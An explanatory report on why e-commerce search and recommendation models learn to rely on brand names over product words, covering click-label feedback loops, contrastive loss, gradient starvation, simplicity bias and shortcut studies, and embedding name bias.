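The resulting labels are as uneven as the catalogues. In *DeepCAT*, Ahmadvand, Javed and colleagues (2021) classed 3,130 of Home Depot's 4,665 categories as minority categories. The best earlier model they tested had an F1 score of 0.293 on these categories and 0.546 on the main test set. They attribute the "severe class imbalance" in Home Depot's data to biased clicking, including customers' preference for certain products at certain times.

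A classifier trained on such labels then affects which products receive clicks. In the JD.com system that Yuan and colleagues described in 2024, one part of the search engine looks for products only in the categories the classifier predicts. A later filter removes products from other categories, even if a different part of the search engine found them. A category the classifier misses therefore gets fewer views and clicks, and so fewer labels in the next round of training. Yuan and colleagues call this a vicious circle and consider it worse for newly created categories. In one of their examples, a new category for bone-conduction headphones had no recorded clicks for the query "earphone" even though it was clearly relevant.

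They tried to break the circle by adding labels based on the similarity between a query and the category names, and information about which categories are related. In a live test, the variety of categories shown to shoppers rose by 2.87% and the purchase rate by 0.65%. The test covered the whole system, so the gains can't be credited to the new labels alone, but they are consistent with the idea that labels from clicks alone had hidden products people wanted.

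The same logic would apply to brands, which Yuan and colleagues did not study. If searches for "samsung" lead only to phones, the company's first refrigerator can collect clicks only from more specific searches, so the next set of labels for "samsung" will again leave out refrigerators.

### Pairs from clicks, purchases and recommendations

A bi-encoder learns from pairs of matching texts instead of category labels. One way to find these pairs is to count clicks on each product after a query. *Semantic Product Search for Matching Structured Product Catalogs in E-Commerce* (2020) describes taking the top 100 products for each query and separating matches from non-matches at a threshold of five clicks. Under that rule, a new Samsung refrigerator with three clicks would count as a non-match for "samsung refrigerator". If it were not among the top 100, it would not appear in the data for that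 query.

Purchases are a stricter signal. In *Semantic Product Search*, Nigam, Lakshman and colleagues (2019) trained a bi-encoder for Amazon on 11 months of search logs, counting a product as a match if a customer bought it after a query. For each purchase, they aimed to include six products the customer saw but did not buy and seven random products.

Purchase data can link a search for one product to a different product of the same brand. Nigam and colleagues warn that models based on click or purchase rates may favour an accessory, such as a phone cover, over the phone itself. They also note that a customer may look for a television and its accessories in one session. If someone searches for "iphone" and buys an iPhone case, the data pairs a phone search with a case that shares the brand name.

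A shop can train a recommender on pairs of products taken from lists of items that customers bought together or that it already recommends together. Items in these lists probably share a brand fairly often, since a phone's charger and case have to fit the phone, but a count from a real shop is needed to support this. An "also recommended" list could also reflect the older system that produced it, including any tendency to recommend products of the same brand.

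### What the contrastive loss rewards

The contrastive loss introduced earlier is max(0, 1 + s(non-match) − s(match)), where s is an item's similarity to the query. Imagine an encoder that records only the brand, so that s is 1 for two texts with the same brand and 0 for two texts with unrelated brands. Real encoders record much more, but this extreme case makes the effect easy to calculate. For the query "Samsung refrigerator":

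| Match | Non-match | s(match) | s(non-match) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung refrigerator | Nike shoe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Samsung refrigerator | Samsung phone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LG refrigerator | Nike shoe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LG refrigerator | Samsung phone | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row the loss is already zero, so the example does not teach the encoder what a refrigerator is. In the second row the brand does not separate the match from the non-match, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by representing something else, such as the product. In the last two rows, a shopper searches for a Samsung refrigerator but buys an LG one. These examples also penalise an encoder that represents only brands.

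Most random non-matches fall in the first row. If Samsung products make up 0.1% of a catalogue, a set of seven random items has about a 0.7% chance of containing one. This depends on the catalogue having many brands. In the invented catalogue, which has only two, half of all random items would share the brand.

An encoder that recorded only the product type would also give the refrigerator 1 and the shoe 0 in the first row, for a loss of zero. That row therefore doesn't favour the brand over the product, and which cue a real model learns depends partly on how training proceeds.

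The two encoders do differ in their average loss over many examples. Suppose refrigerators make up 1% of the catalogue and every match shares both the brand and the product type with the query. One random item in 1,000 shares the brand, so the brand-only encoder has an average loss of 0.001. The product-only encoder's loss is ten times higher, at 0.01, because one random item in 100 is another refrigerator. In a catalogue with a few very large categories, the brand can therefore be the better cue for telling matches from random non-matches.

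A small share of matches from other brands is enough to reverse this advantage. If that share is x, the brand-only encoder's average loss rises to x + 0.001, while the product-only encoder's stays at 0.01, so the brand-only encoder does worse once x exceeds 0.9%. Accessory purchases favor the brand-only encoder, since they add matches that share the brand but not the product type.

Shoppers seem to choose among brands. *KuaiSearch* measures how widely the clicks and purchases for a query are spread over brands, on a scale from 0 for a single brand to 1 for an even spread. The average score was between about 0.58 and 0.68 at every query length. That includes queries that name no brand, so the score could be much lower for a search like "Samsung refrigerator". An encoder that uses only brand names also has no usable information in a search for just "refrigerator". Training on ordinary search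 data therefore encourages a model to learn product words as well as brands. Training a recommender on queries that are product titles does this less, because nearly every title names a brand.

Unlike the loss in the table, the one Nigam and colleagues used at Amazon had a separate similarity target for each kind of product: at least 0.9 for purchases, at most 0.55 for products the customer saw but did not buy, and at most 0.2 for random products. An encoder that used only the brand would meet the target for purchases when the purchased product had the query's brand, and the target for random products when the random product had a different brand. It would miss the target for products seen but not bought whenever they also had the query's brand.

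Using products that customers saw but didn't buy as negatives still might not teach an encoder much about refrigerators. People who search for "Samsung refrigerator" presumably see mostly Samsung refrigerators, and Nigam and colleagues found that the unbought products were usually valid results. The encoder would have to learn about size or price to separate these from the one a customer bought, since the product type is the same. A hard negative such as a Samsung phone would be more useful.

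## Why does training favour the brand over the product description?

Training can favour the brand because it is a more reliable cue than the product description, as in the invented catalogue. But training can also favour a cue that is only as reliable as another, or less reliable, because the model learns it sooner. Once the model has learned that cue, it no longer makes many of the errors from which it would have learned the others. Researchers have studied this effect with artificial data, pictures and text. None of these studies tested brand names, so applying their findings to brands is an inference.

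### How two cues share the credit

Most models learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes with each of the model's weights. It then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and weights with larger gradients change faster.

A classifier with only two weights is enough to show how this works. Code the label as +1 for a phone and −1 for a refrigerator. Code the brand as +1 for brand A and −1 for brand B, and the product word as +1 for "phone" and −1 for "refrigerator". A logistic classifier then calculates

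log-odds(phone) = (brand weight × brand) + (word weight × word).

Under the usual loss for such a classifier, the size of the gradient for the word's weight is the average over all listings of

error × label × word,

where the error is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. The product of label and word is +1 when the word is right and −1 when it is wrong.

Both weights start at zero, so the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5 and the error is 0.5 on every listing. The word matches the label in 90% of listings, so the average of label × word is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the gradient for the word is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The brand matches the label in 95% of listings, so its gradient is only slightly larger, at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

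If training fits the brand's weight first, that weight settles at ln 19 = 2.94, where the classifier gives the brand's usual product a probability of 95%. The error is then 0.05 in the 95% of listings that are for the brand's usual product and 0.95 in the other 5%, so the average error is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Because the word is equally reliable in both sets of listings, its gradient is 0.095 × 0.8 = 0.076, less than a fifth of what it was at the start.

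In this simple model, learning of the word slows but continues until the word's weight reaches ln 9 = 2.20, and training ends with the best possible classifier for the data. If an engineer stops training early, the word will have less weight than it should. Fitting the brand first is an extreme case, since in ordinary training both weights grow together and the slowdown is gradual.

Half of the remaining gradient comes from the 50 exceptions. The 950 listings that fit the brand have an error of 0.05 each, for a total of 47.5, and the 50 exceptions have an error of 0.95 each, which also comes to 47.5. The fewer exceptions a catalogue has, the less the classifier learns about the word once it has fitted the brand:

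| Listings that fit the brand's usual product | Gradient for the word once the brand is fitted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.400 |
| 70% | 0.336 |
| 95% | 0.076 |
| 99% | 0.016 |
| 99.9% | 0.0016 |

If a brand appears with only one product category in the training data, the brand's weight keeps growing and the gradient for the product word falls towards zero. The model therefore learns the product word least from a company that has only ever sold phones, and it is most likely to get that company's first refrigerator wrong.

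If the product word were right in 99% of titles, this calculation would favour it over the brand, because its gradient would start at 0.49 and the brand's at 0.45. But real titles use different names for the same product. Suppose each product has four equally common names, such as "refrigerator" and "fridge", and the classifier has a separate weight for each. Each name appears in a quarter of the product's titles, so its gradient starts at only 0.1, while the brand's is still 0.45. A base model that already places the four names close together would reduce this disadvantage, because one adjustment could serve them all.

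### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of effect. In a simplified network with two features, the more frequent feature reduced the gradient for the rarer one, which the network therefore learned more slowly.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea from the frequency of a feature to its strength, and illustrates it with a thought experiment from earlier work. Suppose a network learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either would give perfect results on the book. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, it makes no more errors, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess. According to the paper, learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and the problem is the failure to learn chess.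 The same distinction applies to brands. A shop may want its model to know that Samsung makes phones, as long as the model also learns what "refrigerator" means.

The paper proves that when two features interact during training, making the stronger one stronger lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. This goes further than the catalogue calculation, in which the word's weight ends at 2.20 however reliable the brand is. The proof assumes two classes, a small penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

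The experiments go beyond those assumptions but vary in how much they show. In one, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The digit's colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures, depending on the set. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. When the test reversed the link between colour and label, a network trained in the ordinary way was 23.7% accurate, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey pictures. However, colour was the more reliable cue in the training data, so even the best classifier for those data would have followed it, and starvation isn't needed to explain the result.

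In a more convincing experiment, researchers trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures showed blond men. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy on the worst group, the blond men, was only 40.4%. The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps a network from becoming very confident because of one feature. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell to 91.6%. Both networks were trained on the same pictures, so the first had failed to use information in them.

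Gradient starvation can also help, because ignoring the weaker features protects a network from overfitting to them when new data resemble the training data. A shop whose brands never change their product range might lose no accuracy by using a model that relies on brand names.

### Simplicity bias

A network can also prefer a cue for its simplicity, not just its reliability or frequency. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found networks that chose the less reliable of two cues because it was simpler. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows.

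In the clearest test by Shah and colleagues, each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on one of these numbers predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly, but this took six cut-offs because the classes alternated in seven bands along the number's range. Small networks trained on these data scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers shuffled the single-cut-off number among the examples, accuracy dropped to 50%, the same as random guessing, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the other 49. Yet networks of the same design reached 100% when trained without it. The outcome was the same across many training settings.

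The networks here did worse than they could have, even on data from the same source as their training data. In the catalogue, by contrast, following the brand works best on the training data.

Each image in a second test joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. Both halves predicted the label, but four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicles alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this test and found networks that do use the vehicles, so networks can learn from the harder half even though ordinary training tends to neglect it.

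A brand name isn't obviously simpler than a product word. By Shah and colleagues' measure, "Samsung" and "refrigerator" are equally simple in a title, since a classifier can use either by checking for a single word. Simplicity bias more clearly predicts a brand shortcut when the category depends on several words together. In "case for Samsung phone", a model has to work out that "case" names the item and "phone" only names what it fits. A model would also have to combine several words if a title gave a door style and a capacity in litres but never said "refrigerator".

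Training may favour brand names because they are common rather than because they are simple. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how models change during training, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. Very early in training, for instance, a language model's predictions follow how common each word is. But the paper points out that networks could instead be favouring patterns that occur often, if simple patterns also happen to be common. A famous brand and an obscure one are equally simple as words, so if a model relied much more on the famous one when both were equally tied to a category, frequency would be the better explanation.

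*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a language model's loss drops as soon as the model recognises a familiar phrase or pattern, even if it has learned nothing deeper about the text. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the product words.

### When more data help

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers a way to predict when a model will move beyond a simple shortcut. It treats learning as compression, in which the aim is to minimise the combined length of a description of the rule and a description of the labels the rule fails to predict. A more complex rule is favoured only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule, and the reduction grows with the amount of data.

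In the invented catalogue, recording the correct label takes an average of 0.286 bits per listing if we know only the brand, and 0.171 bits if we also know the product word. The word saves about 0.115 bits per listing. Suppose that describing how to read the product word takes 50 bits, a figure chosen only for the example. Adding the word to the rule then shortens the total description only after about 430 listings, so a model trained on fewer would do better using the brand alone.

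More data helps in this way only if it contains exceptions. If every brand sells a single product, the brand already predicts every label, so the product word doesn't improve the predictions and a million listings are no better than a hundred. Kasetty and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which the unreliable cue is the complex one and a smaller dataset keeps a model from learning it. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

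### A proof for a small network

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that an easy cue can suppress a harder one in a network that learns its own features, which these accounts leave open. Their proof doesn't rely on the simplification that the network's output is linear in its weights.

Their data are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random. In the catalogue, λ would be 0.05. The network has two layers and trains on fresh examples at every step.

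Training passes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the weights that connect the shortcut to the output come to agree in sign.
2. The network's response to the shortcut then grows exponentially. The response to XOR grows too, but from a much smaller start, and the network soon predicts from the shortcut alone.
3. In the last and longest phase, the network is already confident about most examples, so growth of the shortcut slows. That confidence also suppresses learning of XOR.

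By the theorem, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This is true even after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The main restriction is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the lists get longer. A catalogue with a fixed 5% of exceptions does not meet this condition. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and a simplified analysis but no full proof. In simulations with enough exceptions, some of the network's units learned XOR later in training, while others kept the shortcut. With lists of 100 numbers and 10% exceptions, XOR was still heavily suppressed in the last phase.

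The simplified analysis follows a single unit and leads back to the numbers in the catalogue. The response to the shortcut settles at a level set by ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is ln 19 when λ is 0.05, the same as the brand's log-odds. From there, the response to XOR grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The first part, 2λ(1 − λ), is 0.095, the average error left after the logistic classifier fitted the brand. The full rate is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the network would eventually learn the harder rule in either case but would take about three times as long with 1%.

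The proof applies only partly to product titles. The word "refrigerator" is informative by itself, so it is a much easier cue to learn than XOR. The network in the proof also starts from random weights, while a fine-tuned model starts from a base model that has already been trained on many uses of the word. Real titles contain many useful and misleading cues, and the proof covers only one of each. It shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of suppression, but it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in a shop's model.

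### Where the shortcut sits in a network

A network that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the intended feature, or may have learned it but not used it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated this in image models by dividing each network into six blocks of layers. They trained two copies of a network side by side, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut. The copies shared some blocks, and each remaining block learned from only one kind of data. They varied which blocks were shared and measured errors on clean pictures to estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the extra errors.

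One of their shortcuts was a handwritten digit that matched the photograph's category and was blended strongly into the corner of the photograph. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 network trained on clean pictures misclassified 4.3% of clean test pictures. The error rate rose to 11.5% when 15 of every 16 training pictures had the matching digit, and to 25.3% when 127 of every 128 did. As in the catalogue calculation, the shortcut raised the error rate more when exceptions were rarer.

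No single block accounted for the shortcut. In general, the earlier layers encoded the spurious feature and the deeper layers lost the core feature, which is the one that works on clean data. The first block contributed little in most cases, though, and when the shortcut linked gender to hair colour, most of the encoding took place in the fifth of the six blocks.

The forgetting was much more concentrated. In the main fine-tuning experiments, across three datasets and four types of network, the last block accounted for about 67% to 88% of it. Most of the extra errors disappeared when Tsoy and Konstantinov trained only that block on clean data. The earlier blocks had kept most of the information needed to recognise the object, and the last block had learned not to use it. A text model might similarly represent the word "refrigerator" well and still give it too little weight, but these experiments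 covered only images.

### Feature strength in a language model

A base model's earlier training affects which cues it picks up during fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted from the base model and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it.

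Experiments from 2026 tested which cue a classifier learns when two cues are both perfectly reliable. Every training passage was either Spanish text containing computer code or English prose, so the classifier could separate the two classes by language or by the presence of code. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English text containing code, it classified the passages by language.

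The researchers repeated this with 37 features of text, including tone, sentence length, capital letters and whether a passage contained lies. The features formed 663 usable pairs. They trained on each pair twice, reversing which values went together the second time, giving 1,326 contests. A language model wrote most of the passages and another checked them. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen3-1.7B, a small public language model. Separately, they trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the unmodified base model's internal activations as input.

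The outcome of each contest was the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on the two unfamiliar kinds of passage. The researchers then gave every feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. To test the scores, the researchers calculated them again without one pair and predicted that pair's result:

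| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the predicted margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Sets of three features with a consistent order | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The last row means that if A beat B and B beat C, then A almost always beat C. Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest, and lying was among the weakest.

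For probes, a feature's strength closely matched how much it changed the model's average activations, but the match was much less close for fine-tuning. Many features influenced a fine-tuned model far more than their activations suggested, especially marks that the researchers had planted in the text, and the researchers could not establish why. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected a probe. The weakest features did somewhat better in a larger model.

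The feature closest to a brand name was "entity mention", or whether a passage mentioned one particular city in passing, but the written findings do not cover its results. The planted marks are the next best comparison because they included one ordinary word, "walnut", and one invented word, "vornetic". A brand name is also often a single distinctive word, and it takes up more of a short title than of a whole passage. If brand names behave like planted words, fine-tuning could make a model rely on them more than inspecting the base model would suggest.

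*LoRA Users Beware* (2025) provides similar evidence. It inserted words or symbols that correlated with the correct label into training texts, then fine-tuned language models on those texts with LoRA, a common method that takes relatively little compute. Even a small number of these insertions could control the fine-tuned model's answers, wherever in the text they appeared. But the insertions were artificial, whereas a base model already associates "Samsung" with phones and other products.

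That prior meaning could affect which feature the model learns. In some of the 2026 contests, reversing which values were paired changed the result. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Such changes usually involved features that were already related inside the model, as a brand and its best-known product probably are. A brand's strength measured against one category might therefore not apply to another.

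When the researchers added exceptions, passages in which the two cues conflicted and the label followed the weaker one, the effect depended on the number of exceptions rather than their share of the data. This contradicts the catalogue calculation, in which the gradient depends on the share. If the experimental result applies to products, 50 unusual listings could be about as useful among 100,000 as among 1,000.

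The scores have limits that matter for a shop. They come from tests with two perfectly reliable cues, but neither brands nor product words always indicate the right category. The ranking held only partly when there were several classes instead of two, and a shop may have thousands of categories. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that used neither and gave almost every passage the same label. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

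AI tools wrote much of the researchers' code and ran most of their experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and worries most about how the passages were generated. He or she still puts the chance that the overall account is correct at around 80%.

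## What do search and recommendation models do when a brand appears in a new category?

Bansal and colleagues, who proposed the Samsung refrigerator example, also ran an experiment with real product titles. They fine-tuned a recommender on some kinds of product and tested it on others, where it did worse than the base model had before fine-tuning. The result is from 2022, and the recommender was a bi-encoder built on DistilBERT, a language model that is very small by current standards.

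### Five categories left out of training

The data came from Amazon in 2013. Each example paired a product's title with the titles of the products Amazon recommended on its page, and the model had to predict the recommendations from the titles alone. The researchers removed the five most popular categories from the training queries: automobiles, kitchen and dining, health and personal care, electronics, and tools and home improvement. They then tested the model separately on new queries from the remaining categories and on queries from the five removed categories.

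The withheld products were not completely new to the model. The researchers removed them only as queries, so they stayed on the list of products the model could recommend, and some may have appeared in training as recommendations for other products.

The base model had already been trained on MS MARCO, a large public dataset, to match web searches to passages of text. The measure was precision at rank 1, which here is the percentage of queries for which the model's first recommendation matched one of Amazon's.

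| | Categories in the training queries | Withheld categories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.01 | 30.61 |
| Fine-tuned model | 38.74 | 28.31 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled precision in the categories it covered and lowered it by 2.3 points in the categories withheld from training. The base model scored higher on the withheld categories than on the covered ones, so the withheld queries seem to have been easier to begin with. The ten-point gap between the fine-tuned model's two scores therefore doesn't measure how much precision it lost in new categories.

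Precision fell in all five product categories, by amounts ranging from 1.0 point for kitchen and dining to 1.5 points for electronics. These losses cannot average to the overall loss of 2.3 points, so the breakdown and the main result probably come from somewhat different queries or runs.

Fine-tuning lost nearly all of its benefit on products from a later year. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on 2013 data and tested it on a 2014 catalogue ten times as large, where it scored 26.02 and the base model scored 25.71. On the 2013 data, fine-tuning had added 17 points. According to the abstract, the fine-tuned model did worse than the base model on later products, but in these results it did slightly better.

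### The wrench and the iron

To explain the failure, the researchers measured how much each token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, affects a title's embedding. They masked one token, embedded the title again and calculated

importance of token j = 1 − s(X, X with token j masked),

where X is the title and s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. If masking a token leaves the embedding almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98, the token's importance is 0.02. If the similarity drops to 0.60, its importance is 0.40.

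Bansal and colleagues examined the product title "Rowenta Z100 Non Toxic Soleplate Cleaner Kit", a kit for cleaning the metal plate of an iron. The base model gave all the title's tokens about the same importance, but in the fine-tuned model "rowe" far outweighed the rest. DistilBERT splits uncommon words into fragments, and "rowe" is the first fragment of "Rowenta". The researchers suggest that the model learned to rely on this token because Rowenta products tend to be relevant to other Rowenta products.

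They then gave the models a product title from a different company, "Rowe USA Spoke Wrench - Bagged 09-0001". The base model's top five recommendations were four pipe wrenches and a screwdriver. The fine-tuned model's top five were two kits for cleaning irons and three steam brushes, all from Rowenta.

Here a brand cue overrode the word "wrench" in a model trained on real shopping data, but no brand had entered a new category. Rowe and Rowenta are different companies, and the model confused them because their names begin with the same four letters. A Samsung refrigerator shares its whole brand name with Samsung's phones, so a similar mistake seems plausible, but the researchers did not test such a case.

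In their other example, the title of a "Soleus Air" heater, the fine-tuned model gave the most importance to the word "reflective" rather than the brand, and it recommended reflective tape, reflective shoelaces and a set of bicycle reflectors. The base model wasn't very good here either. Its five recommendations included a heater, a cover for another heater and a mould for ice sculptures. Brand names may therefore be just one of many kinds of words that fine-tuning can overweight when they often appear in both halves of a matching pair.

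The importance score cannot be used to distinguish good cues from bad ones. Masking "wrench", for example, should greatly change the embedding of a wrench. The recommendation lists are better evidence because they show how the model used the cue.

### How much of the loss comes from brands?

Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss in new categories to spurious correlations, such as the one between a brand and its usual product. Two example titles make this plausible, but they cannot explain an average loss over a whole test set. The researchers did not break the loss down by brand. If brand shortcuts caused the loss, it should be largest for brands that appeared in the training data with other kinds of product, and small for brands that did not appear there at all.

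The remedy with the best score in the withheld categories, 31.21, still recommended five Rowenta products for the Rowe wrench. A model can evidently make this brand error and still do well on average in new categories, so the average is a poor measure of how often such errors happen.

Forgetting could also explain part of the loss. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold what the base model learned, so a model can lose general knowledge about wrenches or blenders while it learns about books and toys. It would then do worse on a new category even if it had learned no false link.

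The same paper gives evidence that this kind of loss can be large. The researchers also fine-tuned models to find duplicate questions on internet forums. In one test, they trained on Quora, a general question-and-answer site, and tested on two technical forums, AskUbuntu and SuperUser. They scored the results from 0 to 100 using a strict version of AUC that counts only the range in which a model wrongly matches at most 5% of unrelated pairs. The score fell from 54.0 to 19.8 on AskUbuntu and from 80.7 to about 30.5 on SuperUser. Links between brands and product categories are very unlikely to be the main cause of these drops.

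Whether fine-tuning hurt also depended on how good the base model was. Fine-tuning on a sample of AskUbuntu questions lowered the SuperUser score of the MS MARCO version of DistilBERT from 80.7 to 75.3, but raised the score of a version trained for a different task from 48.5 to 72.7. We would expect a better base model to lose more if fine-tuning made it forget its earlier training, but also if fine-tuning replaced sound matching rules with shortcuts, so the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

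No one seems to have directly replicated the Amazon experiment with the brands labelled. The nearest comparison is *Towards Generalizable Semantic Product Search by Text Similarity Pre-training* (2022), which tested fine-tuned search models on furniture and home goods. The models ranked products better for queries they had seen in training than for new ones. However, products that had appeared in training did worse than new products, a result the paper calls counter-intuitive. Newness alone therefore does not make a product hard to find. But these were individual new products, and a whole new category for a familiar brand could be harder.

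### Shared names and different content

More recent tests directly examine how names affect embeddings. They use the names of people, places and works instead of brands, but they provide more systematic evidence than two product titles do.

In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) compared three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second has the same plot, but the character is called Jelani. In the third, Alejandro hunts the injured bird and eats it. They embedded the stories with 19 models, and 18 of the models placed the two Alejandro stories closer together than the two stories about feeding the bird. The exception was a model from Google.

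They then wrote 50 sets of three paragraphs on the same plan. Each set had a query, a paragraph with the same meaning but different names, and a paragraph with a different meaning but the same names. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model usually rated the paragraph with the same names as closer to the query. Google's model scored 0.584 and the other 18 scored between 0.038 and 0.276. When all three paragraphs had the same names, every model scored at least 0.77, and OpenAI's larger embedding model rose from 0.114 to 0.977. The models could tell the meanings apart, but a difference in names was enough to hide that ability.

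One of the sets comes close to the problem of a brand in a new category, because the same names refer to both rivers and people. The query describes the Ganga and the Yamuna as "two mighty rivers". One paragraph describes the Yangtze, also a mighty river, and the other describes two sisters called Ganga and Yamuna. A DistilBERT model trained on MS MARCO gave the paragraph about the sisters a similarity of 0.70 to the query and the one about the Yangtze 0.54. With the names deleted, the sisters paragraph scored 0.56 and the Yangtze paragraph 0.70.

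That model, whose AUC on the 50 sets was only 0.055, is closely related to the base model in the Amazon experiment. So the Amazon base model may have had the problem too, even though it gave sensible answers for the Rowe wrench. Fine-tuning on shopping data may strengthen an existing reliance on names.

The test was deliberately hard because the names conflicted with the meaning in each set. The effect was smaller on more ordinary text. Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested how well the models recognised paraphrases in 608 pairs of sentences that mentioned a person. Deleting the names raised every model's AUC, but by at most about 0.055. On a task that involved judging summaries, deleting names made a few models worse.

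It also matters whether a name should affect the result. A character in a short story could be called anything, but the researchers point out that the name is essential in an article about Albert Einstein. A brand name falls between these cases because it matters for some searches and not for others.

### Exact matches

A dense retriever is a search model, usually a bi-encoder, that represents texts as embeddings. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested these models in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, using 250 factual questions about people, places and works. They built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and checked which document the model scored higher.

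In one test, the documents differed in how they wrote a name. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one document called the architect "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". Both contained the answer, but the models preferred the exact match. The t-statistics for two of the models were 14.4 and 16.6, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be chance. A t-statistic measures how consistent a preference is, not how large, so we can't use them to predict how many places a product would move in a list of results.

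If shop search models behave the same way, this preference would tend to favour the brand, because "Samsung" nearly always appears identically in a shopper's query and in the catalogue, while one may use "fridge" and the other "refrigerator".

In one test, eight retrieval models had to choose between two documents. One document repeated the name from the question but did not give the answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document included the title three times and otherwise mentioned only that the game had mixed reviews. The models chose the document with the answer in 0.4% to 8.0% of cases.

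This result calls for caution because the document without the answer was also shorter and had the name at the very start, and Fayyaz and colleagues found separately that the models favour both of those features. When both documents opened with a sentence containing the name and only one sentence gave the answer, the better models scored the answer higher. They gave some weight to what the question asked, but other features easily outweighed it. Product titles are all fairly short, so a shop's search engine would rarely have to choose between such unequal texts.

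### Sparse retrieval

The individual numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning, so it is hard to see what the embedding has stored about a brand. This is easier with sparse retrieval, which represents each text as a long list of numbers, one for each word or word fragment in a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all the numbers are zero, and the rest are weights for how much each word counts. To score a product for a query, the system multiplies the query's weight by the product's weight for each word they share, then adds up the results.

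Suppose a model gives the query "samsung refrigerator" a weight of 2 for "refrigerator" and 1 for "samsung". A Samsung refrigerator with weights of 1.5 for "refrigerator" and 2 for "samsung" scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 5. A Samsung phone with weights of 2 for "phone" and 2 for "samsung" scores 1 × 2 = 2. If the query weights were instead 0.5 for "refrigerator" and 4 for "samsung", the refrigerator would lead by only 8.75 to 8.

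Older sparse methods, such as the widely used formula BM25, count words and cannot match "fridge" with "refrigerator". Learned sparse retrievers can, because they add related words that the text does not contain, which is called expansion. The best-known family of these models, SPLADE, uses a language model to estimate how well every word in the vocabulary fits each position i in the text. It then gives word j the weight

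wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + max(0, fitᵢⱼ)),

so a word gets a high weight if it fits well anywhere. Since the weights belong to readable words, anyone can look up what the model associates with a brand.

*Self-Improving Sparse Retrieval Through Heuristic Representation Refinement and Representation-Focused Learning* shows how a search model can misinterpret the query "Why love The Big Apple?", which uses a nickname for New York. In the paper's example, a learned sparse representation of the query gives "apple" a weight of 1.3, "food" 0.8 and "steve" 0.6, but gives "new" and "york" zero. "Steve" presumably comes from Steve Jobs, who co-founded Apple. One recent model, SPLADE-v3, also expanded the query with words related to fruit or to Apple's products, including "phone". Such a link from brand to product could mislead a shop's search engine, although this query did not refer to the brand.

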